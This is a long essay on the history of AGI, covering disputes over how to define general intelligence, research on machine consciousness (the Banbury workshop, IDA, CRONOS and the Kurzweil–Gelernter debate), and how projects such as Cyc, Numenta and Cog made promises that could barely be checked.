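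Commitment to particular designs best explains why researchers with the same goal and evidence kept defending different definitions, and why the roadmap group could agree on tasks but not on their order. This commitment does not make a definition wrong or show that anyone acted in bad faith. A researcher who believes that intelligence is adaptation will naturally build an adaptive system, so the definition may have come before the design. Carnap's requirements could not settle the disagreement, since each researcher could decide how much weight to give to exactness or fruitfulness.

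### Does research need a definition?

Wang argues that anyone who claims to be doing AI has a working definition of it, even if it shows only in their choice of goals and methods. He says this definition largely determines what their research can achieve, and that a project whose members follow incompatible definitions will have problems that no technical solution can fix.

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, disagreed in a reply, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020). He accepted that a definition can help to focus a project and praised how well Wang's suited NARS. But he denied that research without one is misguided, and he wanted a "big tent" in which people with many definitions, or none, could work side by side. He did not think AI was a single thing to be built, and he warned that narrow definitions can exclude people by limiting what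 counts as AI. He also thought Wang's definition failed the requirement of exactness, because a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to understand "insufficient knowledge and resources".

Individual projects support Wang's view. His definition rules out giving NARS a fixed procedure for each type of problem, which determined much of its design, and Legg and Hutter's formula led directly to the work on approximating it. The history of the field as a whole supports Stone, because the researchers who refined the neural-network methods behind today's language models did not first have to agree on what general intelligence was.

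Wang could reply that those researchers had implicit definitions of the functional kind. But if every choice of goal reveals a definition, no research could count as succeeding without one, and the claim that research needs a definition cannot be tested. The more modest claim that writing the definition down helps can be tested, and the evidence for it comes mostly from single projects with a strong theoretical idea. That evidence does not show that a whole field needs to choose one definition, and Wang himself did not want research to wait for a consensus.

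Legg and Veness argued more narrowly that researchers need a definition to measure progress reliably. This holds even if people can build a system without one, because they may improve it for years and still be unable to tell whether it has become more general or has just acquired more skills.

### The same dispute in the 2020s

Researchers still disagree, even though AI systems have become much more capable. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed that AGI should match the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), they based their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities. The systems they tested had a "jagged" profile, strong on tasks that depended on knowledge but critically weak in basic abilities such as storing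 long-term memories.

This definition gives "human-level" a meaning that the 2009 group could not find in Legg and Hutter's formula. It also revives Legg and Hutter's objection to using human intelligence tests for machines, which was that the tests assume the subject is not a collection of special-purpose programs. Wang similarly argued that people start with similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better, but engineers can prepare a computer for the test and nothing else. Testing long-term memory partly meets this objection, because a system that cannot retain anything new does badly, whatever its builders have prepared.

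Aguilera Briones compares this proposal with two others. Researchers at Google DeepMind rate systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which is close to what Voss had in mind. Aguilera Briones concludes that the three proposals measure different quantities.

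Aguilera Briones connects this with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an "essentially contested concept". Gallie meant concepts, such as those of politics and art, that competent people keep disputing because applying them is partly a way of praising something. Aguilera Briones argues that "general intelligence" has several of the properties Gallie listed. Calling a system intelligent praises it as well as describing it, the concept has many components, and rival groups know that others use it differently. He leaves open whether it has all of the properties, but predicts that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the disagreement.

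To illustrate this, he assessed the claim that the generative systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that the claim held under definitions based on performance but not under those based on psychological tests or on learning new skills. Economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration more than an independent test. The systems have improved since then, and some verdicts may have changed.

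His prediction is more convincing about what the term means than about which machines it applies to. In the example with the levers, the maze and the market, the choice of weights mattered only while each agent did well on some tasks and badly on others. A machine that performed well on every kind of task, did most paid jobs and learned new skills as quickly as people do would satisfy nearly all of these definitions. People could then agree that it was generally intelligent without agreeing on what the term meant.

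## Machine consciousness: a separate claim that was often mixed in

A machine could satisfy nearly every definition of general intelligence and still feel nothing. A small research field, called "machine consciousness" or "artificial consciousness", studied whether a machine could be conscious. It formed alongside AGI in the 2000s and shared some of its people. Stan Franklin, who took part in the first AGI workshop, had already built a program that he called "conscious", in quotation marks. Researchers in the field sometimes used "conscious" to mean a set of abilities and sometimes to mean experience itself.

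### From a workshop to a journal

In May 2001 about twenty neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and engineers met at the Banbury Center on Long Island to discuss whether a machine can be conscious. The meeting's programme, the Swartz Foundation's *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), lists the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Owen Holland among the organisers. At the end Koch asked who now thought a machine could be conscious. According to the *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to the papers that followed, all but one of those present raised their hands, to everyone's astonishment. Nobody had taken a vote at the beginning, so the result does not show whether the discussions changed anyone's mind.

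The participants agreed on less than the vote suggests. According to Koch in the Swartz Foundation's *Final Report of the Workshop* (2001), nearly all of them believed that no known law of nature forbids subjective feelings in things that humans design. A person can accept this without any idea how to build or recognise such a thing. Most participants thought a conscious machine would need a sense of self and purpose and the ability to reason about itself. Many held that a machine that could reason about itself and interact meaningfully with people would meet the basic conditions for consciousness. Others argued that none of these functions would produce feelings by itself.

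Holland edited the collection *Machine Consciousness* (2003), which combined philosophical essays with reports from engineering projects. He then won a large grant from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council for the CRONOS robot project. Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, calls this the first major grant for asking how one would design a conscious robot. Aleksander surveys the field in *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines* (2007).

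The main American AI association held a symposium on the subject in 2007, and the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* followed in 2009, the same year as the AGI community's journal. The field was still tiny. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) reports that a Google Scholar search for the field's two names gave only 166 results from 1950 to 2009, compared with 480 since 2020.

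### Weak and strong artificial consciousness

Machine consciousness research aimed both to build functions associated with consciousness, such as attention, imagination and a model of oneself, and to build a machine that has experiences. An engineer could work on the functions without having any opinion about experience.

Researchers borrowed the labels "strong" and "weak" for the two aims from Searle. Elamrani's version draws on Holland's 2003 collection and a 2009 paper by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. It defines "strong artificial consciousness" as AI with phenomenal consciousness and "weak artificial consciousness" as AI that has or simulates the functions of consciousness but has no experience.

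"Weak" and "strong" changed meaning, much as "strong AI" did, and the newer labels classify machines. Much machine consciousness research was weak in Searle's sense, because researchers used computers to learn about the human mind. Elamrani, however, uses "weak" for machines that feel nothing.

This makes the weak label harder to apply than it looks. Someone who calls a program weakly conscious is asserting that it has no experiences, and nobody has a test for that. An engineer who says only that the program has certain functions is claiming less. Elamrani acknowledges the difficulty for a machine that performs all the functions behind human conscious processing. The machine is strong artificial consciousness if those functions are enough for experience, and weak if experience also requires something else, such as living tissue. Its builders could know everything about how it worked and still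 not know which label was correct.

### Aleksander's five components

Aleksander told the Banbury workshop that no machine yet built was conscious, but he thought one could be. He divided consciousness into five components, which he called axioms, and looked for a mechanism in neural networks that could provide each of them:

- Presence: the system represents a world with itself in it.
- Imagination: it can form such representations when nothing is reaching its senses.
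- Attention: it selects what to look at, or what to imagine.
- Planning: it explores possible actions in imagination, guided by what it wants.
- Emotion: it evaluates those plans.

In his example, a person in a restaurant imagines the dishes on offer, likes some more than others, and balances those preferences against a fear of gaining weight.

The first component depends on what Aleksander called "depiction". When you turn your head, the image of a cup moves across your retina, but the cup seems to stay where it is. He argued that this is because the brain combines signals from the eyes with signals from the muscles that move the eyes and head. Neuroscientists had found cells in the cortex that respond to both. The combined activity represents the cup as being in a particular place out in the world.

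His laboratory built computer simulations of such networks and displayed on a screen what they were representing. He based his account of imagination on results showing that feedback connections let a network sustain a depiction without input. This work could support the claim that a machine perceives and imagines in the functional sense, that is, it forms, keeps and uses representations of a world around it.

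Aleksander called his approach "phenomenological", in contrast with Franklin's "functional" one. He assumed that his networks' states had a phenomenal character, and the simulations did not test this assumption, so the name is not evidence that the networks had experiences. The picture on the screen shows an engineer what the network represents, but it does not show whether the network sees anything.

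Aleksander defended the assumption in his workshop abstract, *Conscious Machines?*, where he proposed that when people describe their sensations, they are describing exactly this kind of neural activity, and that nothing stops a machine from having it too. As evidence, he cited models of the visual system that had correctly predicted the hallucinations people reported after taking drugs. That is good evidence that neural mechanisms determine what people see, but it does not explain why the activity comes with any experience at all. It therefore gives no reason to change their mind to a person who doubts that experience and neural activity are identical.

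Critics objected that a robot with these mechanisms would be a "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that behaves as if it were conscious but feels nothing. Aleksander replied that builders would try to show that consciousness didn't need anything beyond these mechanisms, and that critics would have to prove that it did, but neither side had done so.

### Franklin's IDA

Franklin's program was based on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and compete with one another. The winner's information enters a "global workspace", and the brain then broadcasts it to all the other processes, which Baars considered to be the conscious event.

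The program, called IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), was built to find new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. About 300 trained people, known as detailers, did this work full time. IDA exchanged e-mails with the sailors in ordinary English and negotiated with them while taking the Navy's requirements into account. A sailor might write, for example, to ask for a job on shore because her child was ill. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin, Baars and colleagues, 2005) describes IDA's operation as a repeating cycle of nine steps. Most of the work is done by "codelets", small programs that each do one simple task.

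1. Perception codelets pick out features of the message, and IDA interprets it as a request for a shore job.
2. IDA places this interpretation in its working memory.
3. It uses the interpretation as a cue to retrieve related information from its longer-term memories, such as the sailor's previous e-mails.
4. Attention codelets search all this material for anything new, urgent or relevant to a goal. They form coalitions with the codelets that carry the information, and the coalitions compete.
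5. One coalition wins, perhaps the one about the child's illness. Its contents enter the global workspace, and IDA broadcasts them to every codelet in the system.
6. Codelets that can use the information respond.
7. They activate suitable partial plans, such as a search for shore jobs near a hospital.
8. IDA chooses a single action.
9. It carries out the action and starts a codelet that checks the result, so that a failure can compete for attention in a later cycle.

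Franklin and colleagues suggested that people go through a similar cycle five to ten times a second. They also derived hypotheses about human memory from the model. One was that an event can enter a person's long-term memory of facts and events only if the person was first conscious of it. Using the model this way was weak AI as Searle had defined it. The hypotheses were testable in principle, but the model agreed with existing experiments only qualitatively and did not predict their numerical results.

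They reported that IDA was running and had performed as well as the Navy's human detailers. This is evidence that a program with this architecture can do skilled office work. But a conventional program might also be able to assign sailors to jobs, so testing whether the broadcast helped would require comparing IDA with a version that lacked it.

According to Aleksander, the case for calling IDA conscious is that, to a user, it appears to do a task that normally requires conscious deliberation in a person. The same argument would apply to Deep Blue, because chess also requires conscious deliberation in people, yet few would call Deep Blue conscious for that reason. A better argument is that IDA's design makes information in the workspace available throughout the system to guide what it does next, which is close to what Block called access-consciousness.

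In 2001, Franklin claimed to have shown no more than that. In the title of his Banbury talk, he said that his group had a "conscious" software agent running, and continued, "How conscious is it? I don't know." In the abstract of *"Conscious" Software Agents*, he explained that IDA was conscious in the sense of implementing Baars's theory, then asked how anyone could support or deny the claim that it was truly conscious. The 2005 paper used "consciousness" without quotation marks, as the name of a cognitive function, much as psychologists use "memory".

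The distinction became harder to keep in later work. *LIDA* (Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2007), which describes IDA's successor, labelled the relevant part of the program "functional consciousness", but added that in humans the broadcast is thought to correspond to phenomenal consciousness. Franklin and his colleagues acknowledged that the program still lacked the ability to think about its own thinking and perhaps half a dozen senses of self. In a 2009 passage reprinted on a University at Buffalo course page (*Franklin quotes*, 2009), Franklin and his co-authors went further, asking why, if all mammals are conscious, consciousness should not extend to artificial systems that process information in much the same way. This assumes, as a comment on the page points out, that experience depends on function and not on what the system is made of, and IDA's success with sailors does not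 support that assumption.

### Holland's robot with a model of itself

Holland suggested that consciousness might arise in a robot that had to predict the results of its own actions. Before reaching past a glass, a robot can try the movement in an internal model. The model has to include the robot's own arm, because the arm's length and the way it bends affect whether the glass falls over.

In *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, an abstract for the Banbury workshop, Holland and Rodney Goodman suggested that the robot's model would at some stage split into two linked models, one of the world and one of the robot itself. They speculated that the self model would be conscious. In the 2003 collection, they described plans for a series of robots with increasingly sophisticated models, but they had so far worked only with simulations.

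Holland used the grant for CRONOS to build a robot with a human-like skeleton, so that it could engage with the real world and form an internal model of that world and its own interaction with it. Aleksander's survey describes the design and the reasons for it, but no behaviour that would show the robot had become conscious in either sense. If such a robot chose its movements by using a model of itself, that would be evidence of self-representation, which most of the Banbury participants considered necessary for consciousness. It would not show that the robot felt anything, and still less that the self-model, rather than the whole robot, did the feeling.

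Holland drew on the work of Hesslow at the University of Lund, who saw consciousness as inner simulation. Hesslow and Tom Ziemke, who designed a miniature robot called K to demonstrate the idea, did not try to determine whether it had experiences. They claimed only that the question is as legitimate for a robot as for a human or an animal. That is reasonable, but the question is easier to answer for animals, because their brains and ancestry resemble ours.

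### Few results and hopeful names

The philosopher Catherine Legg (not Shane Legg) called Holland's collection stimulating in her *Book review*, but was disappointed that none of the engineering projects seemed to have many real results. One of them, CyberChild, simulated a baby with hearing, touch, hunger and wetness. Its creator, Rodney Cotterill, reported that "no suggestion of consciousness has yet emerged" but saw no fundamental reason why it could not, a position compatible with any outcome. Legg also described the quotation marks around "conscious" in the chapter on IDA as coy, though they did show readers that the word had a special meaning. The same group's later papers marked this less consistently.

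Eric Dietrich, a philosopher who attended the workshop, complained about what he called "hopeful naming". His report of the meeting, *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?*, describes a program that played a game about capturing desert oases with camels. The program concentrated its calculations on one part of the board, which its creators called an "awareness window". The window had to be large enough to include important information but small enough for the program to run at a reasonable speed. The philosopher Andy Clark asked one of the creators, Demetri Psaltis, whether the window made the computer conscious. Psaltis replied that it did not yet, because it still needed integration. Koch then remarked that the first conscious computer might not differ dramatically from its predecessors. Nobody would have asked Clark's question if the creators had called the feature a "search window".

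Drew McDermott had criticised AI researchers for this habit decades earlier, and Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, urged everyone in the field to read him. In a 2007 handbook chapter, McDermott wrote that consciousness was only marginally relevant to AI, because most researchers found other problems more pressing. He thought a system might be conscious because it modelled itself as having sensations and making free decisions, an idea similar to Holland's. But he thought nobody could verify or refute such a theory until AI had solved hard problems such as vision and language.

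### Doing and feeling

Dietrich also had a more general objection. Participants at Banbury suggested many possible causes of consciousness, including language, the integration of information and thinking about one's own thoughts. For each of them, someone could always imagine a computer that had it but was not conscious. Dietrich still thought machines could be conscious, but he thought people would find any physical explanation of consciousness unconvincing, even the correct one. If he was right, being able to imagine IDA or CRONOS feeling nothing is poor evidence that they feel nothing.

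The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad began *Can a machine be conscious?*, his chapter in Holland's collection, by arguing that if "machine" means any physical system that works by cause and effect, then people are machines, so a machine can obviously be conscious. He thought the useful question was which kinds of machine can be conscious, and how.

He compared the brain with the heart. If engineers built an artificial heart identical in structure and function to a natural one, it would make no sense to ask whether it was really a heart, because it would lack nothing that a natural heart has. But if a robot behaved like a person for a lifetime, we could still ask whether it felt anything, and we would all understand the question.

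Behaviour remains the basic evidence for consciousness even if we look inside the robot, because scientists identify the brain activity that goes with consciousness by relying on what people say and do. Harnad concluded that the only available criterion was a lifelong version of the Turing test, and that it would be unreasonable to deny feelings to a robot that passed. But he thought science would never explain how such a robot could feel, only how it does things.

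Harnad placed the limit on what we can know and explain about machine consciousness, not on what engineers can build. Legg's review overstates this position by presenting him as arguing that machines can never reproduce consciousness. Still, no machine from the projects of the 2000s came close to meeting Harnad's criterion, which was to pass a lifelong Turing test.

### Is consciousness one thing?

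Sloman doubted that the question had a single meaning. Most people say that a sleeping person is unconscious, but many of them also say that having a frightening nightmare involves being conscious. These views are inconsistent, because people have nightmares while asleep. In the 2003 collection, he and Ron Chrisley called consciousness a "cluster concept" and warned against claims to have implemented it.

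Sloman and Chrisley wanted to replace the everyday concept of consciousness with more exact ones, as physicists had replaced "warmth" with "temperature". Researchers would design different architectures and find out which capacities each one had. Sloman and Chrisley expected to find many kinds of mind with many gaps between them, instead of a single line between conscious and unconscious systems or a smooth scale. On this approach, IDA, a depicting network and a self-modelling robot could each have some of these capacities, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them was "really" conscious.

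The obvious reply is that temperature does not explain why a hot bath feels warm, and that an exact account of capacities would likewise leave out the feeling. Sloman and Chrisley did not accept this, and thought that once someone had explained all the capacities, including those behind our talk of private sensations, it was "not clear that anything intelligible is left over". Harnad thought the feeling was left over, and that everyone knew what it was. More robot experiments could not settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every result.

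Sloman's point shows that a builder needs to specify which capacity a program has, because otherwise a claim that the program is conscious may be true without anyone noticing. Bryson (2008), in *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness*, asked how people who are unsure what consciousness is can be sure they haven't already built it. She proposed a simple definition based on animal behaviour and used it to suggest which existing AI systems might qualify.

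### Whether AGI needed consciousness

In his 1997 definition of advanced AGI, Mark Gubrud wrote that such systems did not have to be conscious. Pennachin and Goertzel described an AGI as a program with its own worries and feelings. These descriptions conflict only if "feelings" means conscious experiences, but the word can also refer to functions within a program. In LIDA, for example, "feelings" motivate the program and affect how strongly it learns from an event. A program could likewise be said to worry if it kept returning to an unsolved problem and gave it priority over other work.

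The best argument that AGI needed consciousness came from global workspace theory. According to Franklin and colleagues, consciousness lets the brain deal with new or difficult situations that its habitual, unconscious processes cannot handle efficiently. Most AGI researchers wanted a general system to be able to handle new situations. If the theory is right about people, a general machine would probably need something that does the same job, possibly a global workspace.

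But this is an argument for the function. It does not show that the machine must experience anything, or rule out other ways of handling new situations. It gave AGI researchers a reason to study models of consciousness, but not to think that they had to solve the problem of experience first, or that they would have solved it if they succeeded.

### The debate at MIT

In late 2006 Ray Kurzweil debated machine consciousness with David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, before an audience at MIT. The roboticist Rodney Brooks moderated. The transcript, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), shows that they agreed about more than their tone suggests. Both believed that emotion was essential to human thought, that the brain produces consciousness by physical means, and that passing the Turing test would not prove a machine was conscious.

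Kurzweil distinguished apparent consciousness, which observers can test, from subjective consciousness, which they cannot. He argued that a machine would need apparent consciousness to pass the Turing test, because it would have to be convincingly funny, sad or loving. He expected computers to achieve this by around 2030. He said that nobody could build a detector for subjective consciousness without making philosophical assumptions. He himself accepted that a thing is conscious if it seems to be, and called this a philosophical position, not a scientific one.

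By "consciousness" Gelernter meant private mental states that need not have visible effects, such as quietly enjoying a memory. He thought it virtually impossible to create them with software. His argument resembled the Chinese Room. He saw no reason to think that carrying out a program's instructions by hand would create a new consciousness. Kurzweil answered that people imagine a small program when they should imagine a system as complex as the brain, with 100 trillion connections working at once. Gelernter replied that a single ordinary computer can simulate any number of processors working in parallel, only more slowly, so parallelism adds nothing of substance except speed.

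Kurzweil then argued that the same reasoning would show that brains have no understanding, since a neuron only shuffles chemicals, just as a computer only shuffles symbols. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies only on the simplicity of the parts. Gelernter answered that software can move from one machine to another, whereas a mind cannot leave its brain. Kurzweil dismissed that as a limitation of biology. Gelernter did not explain why portability would prevent a system from having experiences.

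Gelernter was more persuasive about the burden of proof. He said that whether anything other than a living organism can produce consciousness is an empirical question, and compared it to whether the pigment ultramarine could be made artificially. For centuries ultramarine came only from the expensive stone lapis lazuli. French chemists produced a substitute in the 19th century, but nobody had been entitled to assume beforehand that they would succeed. Gelernter therefore put the burden on those who thought consciousness needed no extra ingredient, whereas Aleksander had put it on those who thought it did.

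Gelernter and Kurzweil had different standards for attributing a mind. Gelernter would say that an unconscious man has a mind because he is a creature like us, even though he can't answer questions. By Kurzweil's test of apparent consciousness, the man shows no sign of consciousness, while a witty and affectionate robot passes. Gelernter would not credit the robot with a mind based on its conversation, and would first want to know how it worked.

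Brooks asked each of them what would change his mind. Kurzweil talked about modelling the brain, and Brooks pointed out that he had not answered. Gelernter also declined to answer, saying he knew of no general test for private mental states.

None of this affected their views on whether machines could be highly intelligent. Gelernter thought software might produce "powerful unconscious intelligence", and said that people with practical aims could forget about consciousness. So he would have had no reason to object to Kurzweil's definition of a strong AI system.

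### The terms today

Elamrani reports that researchers still use "machine consciousness" and "artificial consciousness" interchangeably. She suggests that it can help to reserve "machine" for work on physical embodiment and "artificial" for work on software. She recommends "synthetic phenomenology" as a broader term for attempts to engineer experience in any material, including brain tissue grown in a laboratory, so that "strong artificial consciousness" can refer to AI systems alone. The field's journal, which used to have "machine" in its title, is now the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*.

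AI developers have implemented most of the features on the field's old lists, such as attention, imagination and language, at least to some extent and often without aiming at consciousness. The exception, according to Elamrani, is experience itself. She thinks current implementations are most likely not conscious in the human sense, but notes that on some philosophical views they could already have a form of experience.

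The Banbury participants voted on whether a machine could ever be conscious, but researchers now have to decide whether particular machines are. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we do not know whether AI systems will have experiences, and that we will build thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed before we find out.

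## What projects promised and how wording made promises hard to test

Some of the people who disagreed about definitions were also running projects, and had to tell sponsors, customers or readers what they were going to build. To check such a promise later, a reader needs to know what the project would deliver, by when, and how to recognise it. The promises made for Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, included more dates and details than most. Cyc therefore has the clearest record of failure, since there is hardly any record of whether vaguer projects succeeded or failed.

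### Cyc's targets

Cyc began with a practical aim. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wrote that large programs fail on problems their builders did not foresee and take too much labour to write. Expert systems had both faults. The three proposed to spend the next decade building a base of everyday knowledge that other programs could fall back on.

Bigger promises followed. Peter Kassan, in *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 attack on the whole field in the magazine Skeptic, lists the ones with dates:

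- By 1994, Cyc would contain 30 to 50 per cent of "consensus reality", roughly the knowledge that people assume everyone shares.
- Also by 1994, it would add to its knowledge by reading online text and asking questions about it, so that people would no longer have to enter everything.
- By 2001, it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge.

*CYC: A Midterm Report* (Lenat and Guha, 1990) reviewed the project's first five years and argued that it might conclude at the end of the next five, about 1995. Kassan calculated 1996 from the word "midterm" and the 1984 starting date. As Kassan describes it, the report's conclusion set out a good, a better and a best outcome for the end of the decade, and even the best was only a foundation for "true A.I." in 2015. A sponsor could have concluded from the report either that the work was half done or that the real goal was 25 years away.

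Lenat (1995) wrote that his team knew from the start that it had little chance of success. The team had to find ways to represent time, causality, belief, emotion and much else, and to build tools that kept dozens of people working consistently on one enormous knowledge base. He now expected Cyc to start gathering knowledge by reading and learning. R. V. Guha, his co-author on the midterm report, had left the year before. Kassan quotes Guha as saying in 1995 that people generally viewed Cyc as a failed project, and that the team had been killing itself to create "a pale shadow of what had been promised". Guha still thought typing in a lot of knowledge was an interesting idea, but he blamed the way Cyc represented that knowledge.

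In 2002, a year after the date for human-level knowledge, Cyc's website still quoted Lenat as saying that the project stood "on the threshold of success". Pennachin and Goertzel, who were building a rival system, wrote in their introduction to the AGI book that Cyc had begun as an attempt to create true AI but had soon moved away from that aim. In their view, it had produced a useful knowledge base and a complicated reasoning program, but had no systematic plan for building an autonomous intelligence. Stephen Reed of Cycorp had told them that a new project, CognitiveCyc, was meant to return Cyc to that goal.

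By the mid-2000s, people on the Cyc project were describing the original plan differently, as a series of ten-year efforts on entering knowledge, then on language, then on automated discovery, each taking between two and ten person-centuries of work. If these came one after another, the plan would have run until about 2014. Some of the founders may well have had this schedule in mind in 1984, but it does not fit the target of human-level knowledge by 2001.

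Lenat gave his own account in *The Voice of the Turtle*, a 2008 article in AI Magazine that grew out of a light-hearted talk to colleagues two years earlier. He criticised the Turing test and then listed ten things that had delayed what he called "a true strong AI", using "strong AI" to mean a capable machine, as Kurzweil did. He was explaining why the whole field was late, which is less awkward than explaining why Cyc had missed its own dates.

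### Four other projects

Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, announced the company Numenta on 24 March 2005. Newspapers from New York to San Francisco reported it. According to Kassan, the company would apply neuroscience to achieve human-level AI. Its machine would learn through artificial senses, build a model of its world, notice analogies, make predictions and solve problems. Kassan pointed out that Turing had suggested something similar in 1948, and that thousands of papers on modelling the brain already existed.

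Goertzel's company Novamente succeeded his earlier company, Webmind, which closed in 2001 after the dot-com crash. Novamente's design combined ideas from several branches of AI. Goertzel and Pennachin reported that simply connecting different kinds of modules did not work, and that they had to reinvent most of the ideas to fit a common framework. They thought an approach like theirs had "an excellent chance of making it to the AGI finish line". They also called researchers' intuitions about their own projects "highly chancy", and said that many contributors to their book had to be seriously wrong because the designs in it contradicted one another.

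Peter Voss's company, Adaptive AI, was developing a design called a2i2 that combined several neural-network learning methods. The design imitated what brains do at a fairly high level, without copying their cells. The company wanted to reach the level of a small mammal before attempting human level.

Cog was a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks's group at MIT started building in the 1990s. Kassan reports that its builders first wanted it to show the intelligence of a six-month-old infant and eventually that of a two-year-old.

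| Project | Main term | Promise | What would have counted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | "True AI"; human-level knowledge | Reading for itself by 1994; human-level breadth and depth by 2001 | Clear for reading, unclear for "consensus reality" | A large knowledge base and specialised applications; people were still entering knowledge in the mid-2000s |
| Numenta | Human-level AI, in Kassan's account; "intelligent machines", in Hawkins's words | To build intelligence on principles taken from the brain | Learning, prediction and problem-solving, with no stated level | No human-level machine |
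| Novamente | Artificial general intelligence | An "excellent chance" of success, with no date | Achieving complex goals in complex environments | No general intelligence |
| Adaptive AI | Artificial general intelligence | Small-mammal level first, human level later | Learning in any domain without reprogramming | No general intelligence; in 2023 Voss was still explaining why nobody had built one |
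| Cog | Child-level intelligence | A six-month-old's intelligence, then a two-year-old's | Behaviour typical of those ages | According to Kassan, it never matched a six-month-old |

None of the five reached its general goal, but the table cannot show which ideas were bad. A good idea with too little money would have had the same result in the last column.

### Half of what?

Kassan had a good objection to Cyc's first target, which was to contain 30 per cent of consensus reality. Checking that figure requires knowing how large consensus reality is and what to count. "Every person has a mother" could be one fact, or several billion if each person's mother counts separately. Cyc's design made this worse, because the program was supposed to work out new facts from old ones. A team could raise its percentage by counting these derived facts, or lower it by identifying a subject it had neglected,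 such as how to behave at a funeral.

In 1985, Lenat's team could instead have written down a sample of 1,000 everyday questions, sealed it, and promised that Cyc would answer half of them by 1994. People would have argued about the choice of questions, since the result depended on it, but that argument would have been over by 1985, before anyone knew how well Cyc would do.

"Human-level breadth and depth of knowledge" is easier to test, because the program can be compared with people. It still leaves open whether Cyc had to know as much as an average adult or use that knowledge as well as one. An encyclopaedia covers more subjects than any person knows, but it can't use that information to work out whether someone should take an umbrella.

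In later writing, Voss and Jovanović say that early general systems will by definition do very badly on existing narrow tests and on professional exams. This may be true, since a child would also fail a law exam. But a system on the wrong track would fail too, so an investor couldn't use the scores to tell a promising project from a hopeless one. They also suggest, as the short answer to why AGI had not arrived, that no project had combined the right theory with enough money, an explanation that could be given after any failure.

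They could have made their theory easier to test by saying what an early system should do better than a conventional one, even while it does worse on exams. If learning is the essential thing, as in Voss's own definition, a small-mammal system should need fewer examples than a conventional one to learn a new skill, and should keep its old skills while doing so.

### An easier promise and a harder one

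A project can also describe its goal in words that could mean something easy or something hard to achieve. People tend to assume the harder goal when the project is announced, but the project can satisfy the wording by achieving only the easier one.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, an undated paper, Lenat wrote that his goal was "mental amplification". He wanted computers to help the mind as cars help the legs and microphones the voice, not to replace people at their tasks or to explain consciousness or human thought. By that standard, a program that helps a doctor find the right patients for a study is already a success. The goal is sensible, but spreadsheets and search engines also meet it, and it has little to do with knowing as much as a person. Kassan, however, says that Cyc's stated goal was at least to pass an unrestricted Turing test. Lenat may have held both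 aims, one for the near future and one for the far, but whether Cyc worked depends on which aim is used to judge it.

Kassan may have chosen the harder meaning of "intelligent" when he wrote that Numenta was after human-level AI. He quotes Hawkins as saying only, "Yes, we can build intelligent machines." A machine that learned to predict its next sensory input might count as intelligent under Hawkins's description and still fall far short of a person. If Numenta had built one, Hawkins could have declared it a success while Kassan declared it a failure.

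Kassan raised another problem about Cog. Psychologists usually treat a person's intelligence as fairly stable while the child's behaviour develops, so "the intelligence of a two-year-old" has to mean the behaviour that people regard as intelligent at that age. A real two-year-old will eventually hold adult conversations because the child has a whole human brain, but a robot that copied a two-year-old's behaviour might never get any further. The same objection applies to the 2009 AGI roadmap, which used child development as a rough scale, although its requirement that systems handle new tasks without reprogramming partly answers this objection.

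The ambiguity need not have been deliberate. A founder with a small budget will naturally talk about both the ambitious system they hope to build and the modest one they can afford, and "intelligent" is the right word for both. Listeners usually don't know which one the founder means.

### When a product counts as a step

Projects with general aims often sold, or hoped to sell, something specialised along the way. Cyc's list of publications includes work from 2010 on answering clinical researchers' questions about patient records. Pennachin and Goertzel said that none of the approaches in their book had been very successful as AGI, but that several had been useful in particular fields, "narrow-AI style".

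Such products are good evidence that a team can build software, but it is harder to say what they show about the general goal. A company can call a hospital program a step towards general intelligence if it works, and say that medicine was never the point if it doesn't. Goertzel had argued that specialised programs contribute little to general ones, so by his own standard Novamente would have needed some further reason to cite its commercial work as progress.

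One way to test such a claim is to measure how much new knowledge each application needed. If Cyc's common sense was general, each application should have needed less than the one before. Suppose that a first product takes 20 person-years of knowledge entry, a second in an unrelated field takes 12, and a third takes five. That would be strong evidence that the later products were reusing shared knowledge. If all three took 20, the company would in effect have built three separate expert systems. Cyc's developers were in a good position to report such numbers, because they had originally offered the knowledge base as a way to reduce this work.

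Voss and Jovanović describe commercial pressure as part of the "narrow AI trap", and they are probably right about it. A customer who pays for a working system this year is unlikely to care whether the programmers or the machine supplied the intelligence. But a team can also use the trap as an excuse, because outsiders can't tell whether customers distracted it or it ran out of ideas about general intelligence.

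### Promises that were clear and failed

Cyc's promise to learn by reading was clear enough to test, and the project did not keep it. The target date was 1994, and any visitor to the office could check whether people were still typing in the knowledge. More than ten years later they were, and Pennachin and Goertzel describe "a large group of highly-trained knowledge encoders" doing this work. In 2015 Cyc's researchers were still publishing work on how to get the program to read. The project missed its target under any reasonable definition of "reading". Either extracting knowledge from ordinary text was much harder than Lenat thought in the 1980s, or the knowledge already in Cyc helped with it much less than he thought.

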